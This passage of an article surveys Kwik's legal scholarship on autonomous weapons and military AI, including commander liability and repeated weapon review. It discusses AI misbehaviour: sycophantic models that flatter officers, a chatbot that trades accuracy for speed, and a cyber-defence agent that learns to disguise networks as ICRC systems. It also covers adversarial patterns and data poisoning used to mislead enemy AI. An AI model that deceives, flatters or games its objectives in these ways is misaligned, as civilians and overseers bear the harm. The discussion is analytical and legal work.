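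Conscious risk-taking, which many lawyers call recklessness, lies between these. The prosecutor must show that the commander saw a risk and took it anyway. With artillery, the risk can be quite concrete, such as when shells scatter over 200 metres and a market is 100 metres from the target. With opaque AI, the commander may know only that the system sometimes fails, not how or why. Kwik calls such risks "generic" or "unknown". If awareness of a generic risk were enough for recklessness, nearly everyone who used an AWS would be reckless, but if it were never enough, commanders could knowingly endanger civilians and escape punishment because they did not know how likely the harm was.

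Negligence may not fill this gap, because the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. Even carelessness that is easy to prove may not be a war crime under it.

The law thus gives commanders a reason not to find out too much about a system's risks. Kwik uses the term "manufactured ignorance" for the result, in which a commander could learn more, for instance by studying earlier deployments, but deliberately doesn't, for operational or practical reasons.

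He treats honest ignorance differently, in a section of the book on "judicious gaps", a phrase that implies that the law is sometimes right to punish nobody. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, quotes that section's definition of a genuine accident: "notwithstanding all feasible precautions employed, a failure occurs". It also covers outcomes that nobody could foresee despite due diligence or extensive technical training. His hypothetical case is a drone that kills civilians because a pattern on their traditional clothes, seen from one angle, misleads its model. Reviewers had tested the drone on typical local clothing and found no problem.

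It is hard to see whom a court should convict for the first of those deaths. But Kwik imagines several platoons reporting similar incidents over a month. A commander who avoided those reports and kept flying the drone would be in a much worse legal position than the one who launched it on the first day, even though both could truthfully say they didn't know about the pattern.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the idea that mistakes in targeting will always leave such accountability gaps. Kwik's account is partly compatible with that view, since commanders with better information about failures could call fewer risks unknown. The remaining disagreement is about genuine accidents, where more criminal liability would mean punishing people who had done everything feasible.

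### Regulating or prohibiting AWS

Around the time of his defence, Kwik explained his views on regulation in two interviews. He told the Asser Institute (2024) that it is "almost impossible to prohibit the military use of AI" because AI has so many advantages. He proposed reinterpreting existing IHL in light of AI's characteristics instead of writing entirely new laws.

Kwik told Koene that responsibility lies primarily with the commander, who controls how a system is used and can adjust settings such as how precisely it selects targets. But others can be responsible too. If a racist programmer has made the system target certain ethnic groups, Kwik would blame the programmer.

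This is in slight tension with the blog post, where he says a commander has quite limited influence over an AWS because its reliability and understandability are already fixed when it arrives. The best way to reconcile the two is probably that the commander can still refuse to use the weapon, but that works only if the commander has accurate information. If the state supplied a misleading IOE, it seems wrong to put most of the blame on the commander for trusting it.

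Military usefulness alone doesn't make a ban impossible. Kwik himself reminded Koene that treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and he said he would not rule out international agreements on certain autonomous weapons. His pessimism therefore applies to a far broader ban on military AI in general, which would also cover software that sorts intelligence or plans supply routes.

Supporters of new prohibitions argue that AWS would have "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones (quoted in Wood, 2025). For example, the weapons might miss the subtle signs that a soldier is surrendering or unconscious. Supporters also argue that some AWS are so unpredictable that any use of them is indiscriminate.

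Kwik's method turns these objections into questions about a particular weapon in a particular place. An AWS that can't recognise surrender might be unacceptable against infantry but acceptable against incoming missiles, and a general ban would forbid both uses. But the method works only if many commanders apply it honestly and well, under pressure, against enemies who may not do the same. A ban on a type of weapon requires much less of them. This difference will matter more if Sari is right that AI will probably spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and more environments. Until recently, it was used mainly in places with few civilians.

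Laugrand blames states' conflicting interests for the lack of progress in the UN expert group they created in 2016. But according to Lundgren and Wood, the group did agree in 2026 to define lethal AWS as systems that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results without an operator's intervention. Lundgren and Wood consider this definition far too broad, since even a weapon that only attacks objects can kill people when debris falls on a town. Because the definition is based on autonomy, a treaty that used it could also cover weapons without data-driven AI, which are outside the scope of Kwik's book.

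Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, suggests that AWS could be "fundamentally incompatible with the general humanitarian ethos underlying IHL" even if their users follow every rule. No improvement in the technology or in commanders' training would remove this objection, and Kwik's flowcharts cannot address it because they test only whether an attack complies with the rules.

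## Research at the Asser Institute and present role, up to December 2026

Kwik was already working at the Asser Institute when he defended his dissertation in February 2024. The institute studies public and private international law and European law, and military AI is one of its subjects. His post is part of ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch project on the ethical, legal and societal aspects (ELSA) of military AI. In July 2026 the institute still listed him as a researcher attached to the project, and no change seems to have been publicly announced since.

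The Dutch Research Council funds the ELSA Lab Defence project through the national research agenda. According to the Asser Institute's *Research funding for ELSA Lab Defence project on military artificial intelligence* (2022), the research organisation TNO leads the project. The partners include Leiden University, TU Delft, the Netherlands Defence Academy, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the Dutch Ministry of Defence. The Asser Institute applies the project's methods to particular cases and tests them in exercises, simulations and training for defence staff and policymakers. According to Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence*, the project runs from 2022 to 2027. The partners say they want to build something "independent", although they include the Ministry of Defence, which would use the AI.

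### Misleading an enemy's AI

After a dissertation about the commander who launches a weapon, Kwik wrote *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) about the enemy who tries to mislead it. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle, even when they rotated it. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a blog post about the article, Kwik imagines an armed force smuggling such turtles into an occupied town. In this scenario, a vendor gives them away at the market, and the occupier's autonomous guns shoot dozens of people carrying them home.

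The occupier's guns fired the shots, but its enemy caused them to fire. It matters which of the two carried out the attack, because many of the rules that protect civilians bind only the attacker. If handing out the turtles is an attack, the enemy must comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. If it is only a countermeasure, like a smokescreen, the enemy must still take constant care to spare civilians, but does not have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Kwik worries that each side could say the other was the attacker, and that neither would take precautions.

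The law of war defines attacks as acts of violence, and using a plastic turtle is not a violent act. Cyberattacks raised the same problem, and many lawyers now ask whether an act has violent effects that the person carrying it out could foresee. Kwik applies this test to countermeasures, which he sorts by what the enemy is trying to achieve.

| What the enemy wants the AI system to do | Is the countermeasure an attack? |
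|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Fire at false targets, no matter who gets hit | Yes, if the enemy can reasonably foresee the harm |
| Overlook soldiers or equipment | Usually not |
| Make more errors of any kind | Yes, if the enemy can reasonably foresee the harm |

The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide by a group of legal experts, places an attacker's duties on someone who intends an enemy weapon to strike indiscriminately. Kwik goes further and also places them on someone who only foresees that it will. People often can't see the patterns that mislead an AI system, so even a careful owner may be unable to protect civilians from them. Kwik's broader rule seems right, since the person who made the pattern may be the only one who knows about the danger. The owner must still monitor the system and step in if it starts to endanger civilians.

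The test works less well for sabotage long before an attack. Someone who corrupts a model's training data may have no idea where the enemy will use the weapon, and Kwik thinks it unreasonable to expect a proportionality assessment from them, so saboteurs who know less about the consequences have fewer duties. Kwik's account of commanders has a similar problem with manufactured ignorance. The duty of constant care fills part of the gap, but it is much vaguer than the rules on attacks.

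Kwik also concedes that evidence of what the enemy knew will often be missing. He thinks his framework will mainly help people who act in good faith and want to know their duties beforehand.

### Rules of engagement and repeated assessment

In 2025, Kwik published two proposals for armed forces that use AI themselves. One was about rules of engagement, the directives that tell forces when and how they may use force. In November 2024, he led a workshop at the Asser Institute where legal, military and technical experts tried to write instructions for a fictional AI system. In *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kwik, Zwanenburg, Took and colleagues reported that the experts still considered rules of engagement fundamental but doubted that the usual numbered rules could deal with AI's complexity and unpredictability. They favoured more flexible directives written for a particular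 context.

*Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, published in Articles of War, is more optimistic and calls rules of engagement "a well-suited tool". The disagreement may be small, because both sides want armed forces to turn general law into specific orders.

An order can only deal with known risks. Kwik's paper on iterative assessment is about risks that appear only once a system is in use. One of its two hypothetical cases is the drone misled by a pattern on traditional clothes. In the other, a chatbot advises officers on targets. The officers are under pressure and write hurried prompts, and the model has learned to respond to urgency by putting speed before accuracy. After a month, a campaign group reports that many of the approved targets were civilian, which shocks even the model's engineers.

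States usually review a weapon before they adopt it, and some review it again if it changes. The drone and the chatbot stayed the same, but people learned something new about them, which Kwik calls an "epistemic transformation". He therefore wants reviewers to treat every approval as provisional, keep collecting data from the field and revise the approval when necessary. This could take longer than a month, so he also wants commanders to track civilian harm after their attacks and share reports with each other and with their superiors.

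Kwik says that Bayesian reasoning, which updates a probability as evidence comes in, strongly inspired this approach. Some invented numbers show why sharing reports matters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the drone has a fault that makes it mistake local civilians for fighters. If it has the fault, each platoon has a 60 percent chance of seeing a wrongful strike in a given month. If it doesn't, the chance is 5 percent. After one platoon sees a wrongful strike, the probability of the fault is

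$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.6}{0.01 \times 0.6 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.11$$

At 11 percent, a commander might attribute the strike to bad luck. If three platoons each see one such strike, the probability rises to about 95 percent, assuming the incidents are otherwise independent. But if nobody shares reports, each commander's estimate will still be 11 percent.

Once commanders know about the pattern, Kwik would accept several responses. They could stop using the drone, fly it only where there are no local civilians, or use it only for defence in such places. He would not accept merely checking that nobody is wearing the distinctive clothes, because nobody has yet confirmed that the clothes are the cause. Officers using the chatbot could avoid words like "faster", but a model that detects urgency may also detect anger or desperation. Kwik thinks it would be most prudent to retire the chatbot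 and test it extensively.

He presents all this as best practice, not binding law. Much of it is already in military doctrine, but armed forces often don't follow it. Kwik cites Hathaway and Khan's finding that American assessments after attacks were often slow and incomplete, and focused mostly on whether the attack had achieved its military aim. Tracking civilian harm also takes people and equipment away from other tasks.

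Commanders who fear prosecution also have a reason to keep themselves ignorant rather than improve reporting. Kwik doesn't really address this incentive because he assumes that users act in good faith. His proposal would probably help armed forces that already want to learn from their mistakes, but it gives other forces little reason to do so.

### Sycophantic military AI

Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, examined sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) gives the example of a system that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. The institute adds that the Dutch army is developing its own version of ChatGPT, DefGPT, to help personnel in wartime.

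Sycophancy is a by-product of training. Models learn from human writing, which tends to be affirming and to avoid confrontation. People then rate the models' answers and give higher ratings to those that match their own beliefs, so the models learn to agree with them.

In the short term, Kwik expects sycophancy to worsen officers' existing biases. For example, an officer who suspects that a building is a command post might ask the system, get a yes and treat it as a second opinion. But if the system would have answered yes whatever the building was, its answer is not evidence. In the long term, he expects whole organisations to trust such systems too much.

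Developers can train models on examples in which someone challenges a false assumption, and can penalise answers that are agreeable but inaccurate. Kwik argues that these methods will never remove sycophancy completely, so armed forces must also train users to recognise it and to avoid language that triggers it. For example, an officer could ask what the building is used for instead of asking the system to confirm that it is a command post. He also suggests tools and procedures to limit the damage when sycophancy occurs. User training has the same weakness as telling officers to avoid the word "faster", since it protects only against triggers that someone has already found. Kwik recommends it in addition to better design, and it does not seem sufficient on its own.

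*Digital Yes-Men* is a theoretical paper. Kwik did not test whether sycophantic AI changes officers' decisions or makes armed forces trust it too much.

Civilian research gives some support to the short-term prediction. HKU Business School's *AI Sycophancy* describes a study in which AI went along with users' behaviour about 49 percent more often than humans did. When the behaviour was one that society generally considers wrong, such as cheating on a partner, the AI defended the user about 51 percent of the time. In later experiments, people who received this validation became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise. The effect could be weaker for officers choosing targets, because they have colleagues and legal advisers who may disagree with them. The study doesn't show whether organisations come to trust AI too much over time.

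Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" in June 2026 and urged action to stop it from harming military operations. So the concern has spread beyond academic lawyers, but the warning isn't evidence that sycophancy has already caused harm in the field.

Diplomats have paid more attention to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that the draft text of the UN expert group on AWS mentions this bias. The two problems can reinforce each other, because an officer may defer to a machine that is only repeating the officer's own opinion.

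### Can an army deceive a machine unlawfully?

Kwik has also co-written two posts about AI and deception for *Articles of War*, the blog of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs the company Mercury Autonomous Systems, discuss AI agents that defend military computer networks. Such an agent can learn by trial and error which actions lead to the fewest successful attacks. It might learn that attackers tend to spare the ICRC's systems, and then disguise the military network as one of them. Kwik and Wiese argue that this is feasible because many agents can already set up decoys, but they don't report a real case.

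They conclude that the disguise would be unlawful even if nobody intended or foresaw it, because they read Article 38 of Additional Protocol I as an absolute ban on improper use of the red cross emblem. They rely on a commentary that treats improper use as a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". That supports the view that the trick need not succeed, but not that intent is irrelevant. The treaty's wording is better evidence, because it forbids "improper use" of the red cross but only deliberate misuse of some other signs, such as the flag of truce. So their conclusion seems right for the red cross, but an agent that learned to fake a flag of truce might not break the rule.

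It is also unclear what counts as an emblem online. A fake website with a red cross is a fairly easy case, but lawyers disagree about domain names, network addresses and metadata. Disguising the network as an ordinary civilian one seems lawful if the agent only defends. Kwik and Wiese want developers to train agents not to imitate protected organisations. They also want those organisations to adopt digital emblems that others can authenticate, like one the ICRC has been testing.

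The second post is about perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting their trust in a legal protection and then betraying it. Unlike misuse of the red cross, it requires both intent and harm. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts the codes of a medical convoy. The defenders' AI recognises the codes and holds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill people.

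The obvious objection is that article 37 of the Protocol refers to leading an adversary "to believe" that someone is entitled to protection, and software doesn't believe anything. In the 2024 article on countermeasures, Kwik himself preferred the view that the rule protects only humans from deception, because machines "are just executing their programming". The 2026 post takes the opposite position without mentioning the change.

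White, Kwik and Velenczei reply that the legal test should be how the deception works. In their view, the enemy's system has relied on a false signal in the legally relevant sense if the signal makes it hold fire as the law requires and the deceiver exploits this to attack. They argue that the rule exists to keep signs of protection reliable. If deceiving machines were lawful, the armed forces that programmed their AI most carefully to spare ambulances would be the easiest to attack, and they would have a reason to make it ignore the signs.

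This is a strong argument about what the rule should cover. It fits the treaty's text less well, although the "adversary" could be read as the army behind the machine. Criminal trials are harder, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires judges to interpret crimes strictly. A court might reasonably acquit someone who deceived only software, even if the state had broken the treaty.

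Proving intent would also be difficult. Clothing that makes a classifier mistake a soldier for a bush is camouflage, but clothing designed to make it classify the soldier as a medic could be part of a perfidious attack. Kwik pointed out in 2024 that the soldier's side may know only that the pattern works, because it can't see how the enemy's system has labelled the soldier. White, Kwik and Velenczei limit their argument to deliberate deception and accept that a state could blame the deception on what its AI had learned on its own.

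### The Lieber Manual and other current work

Kwik is on the drafting team for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which is meant to settle how existing international law applies to military AI. The institute describes it as a practical guide for commanders and legal advisers. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project, and its managing director is Klaudia Klonowska, who has also been a researcher at the Asser Institute. The manual will cover human rights law and state responsibility as well as international humanitarian law. Its focus on existing law fits Kwik's 2024 proposal to reinterpret that law for AI. The manual will not bind states, so its influence will depend on whether their lawyers use it.

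Drafting of the manual began in January 2025, and experts were still holding workshops for it in spring 2026. The Lieber Institute expects the project to continue into 2027, while the Centre for International Law's *CIL Contributes to New West Point Manual on International Law* gives 2028 as the publication date. Both could be right if the drafters finish in 2027 and the manual comes out in 2028.

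Kwik has also been working on an online toolkit to show developers, buyers, commanders and operators which factors affect whether an AI system complies with the law. When he presented it in Brussels in June 2026, he took the claim that a system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers and asked what happens if someone uses it in a desert. The toolkit explains how to evaluate each factor and how it relates to others, including which combinations are dangerous. One factor is how long users take to notice the harm a system has caused, which was the main problem in his drone and chatbot cases. He planned to make the toolkit freely available in the last quarter of 2026.

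The Asser Institute also lists Kwik as an academic associate of the ICRC, an adviser to a project called STEADFAST and an editor of the law journals *Praxis* and *Patria*.
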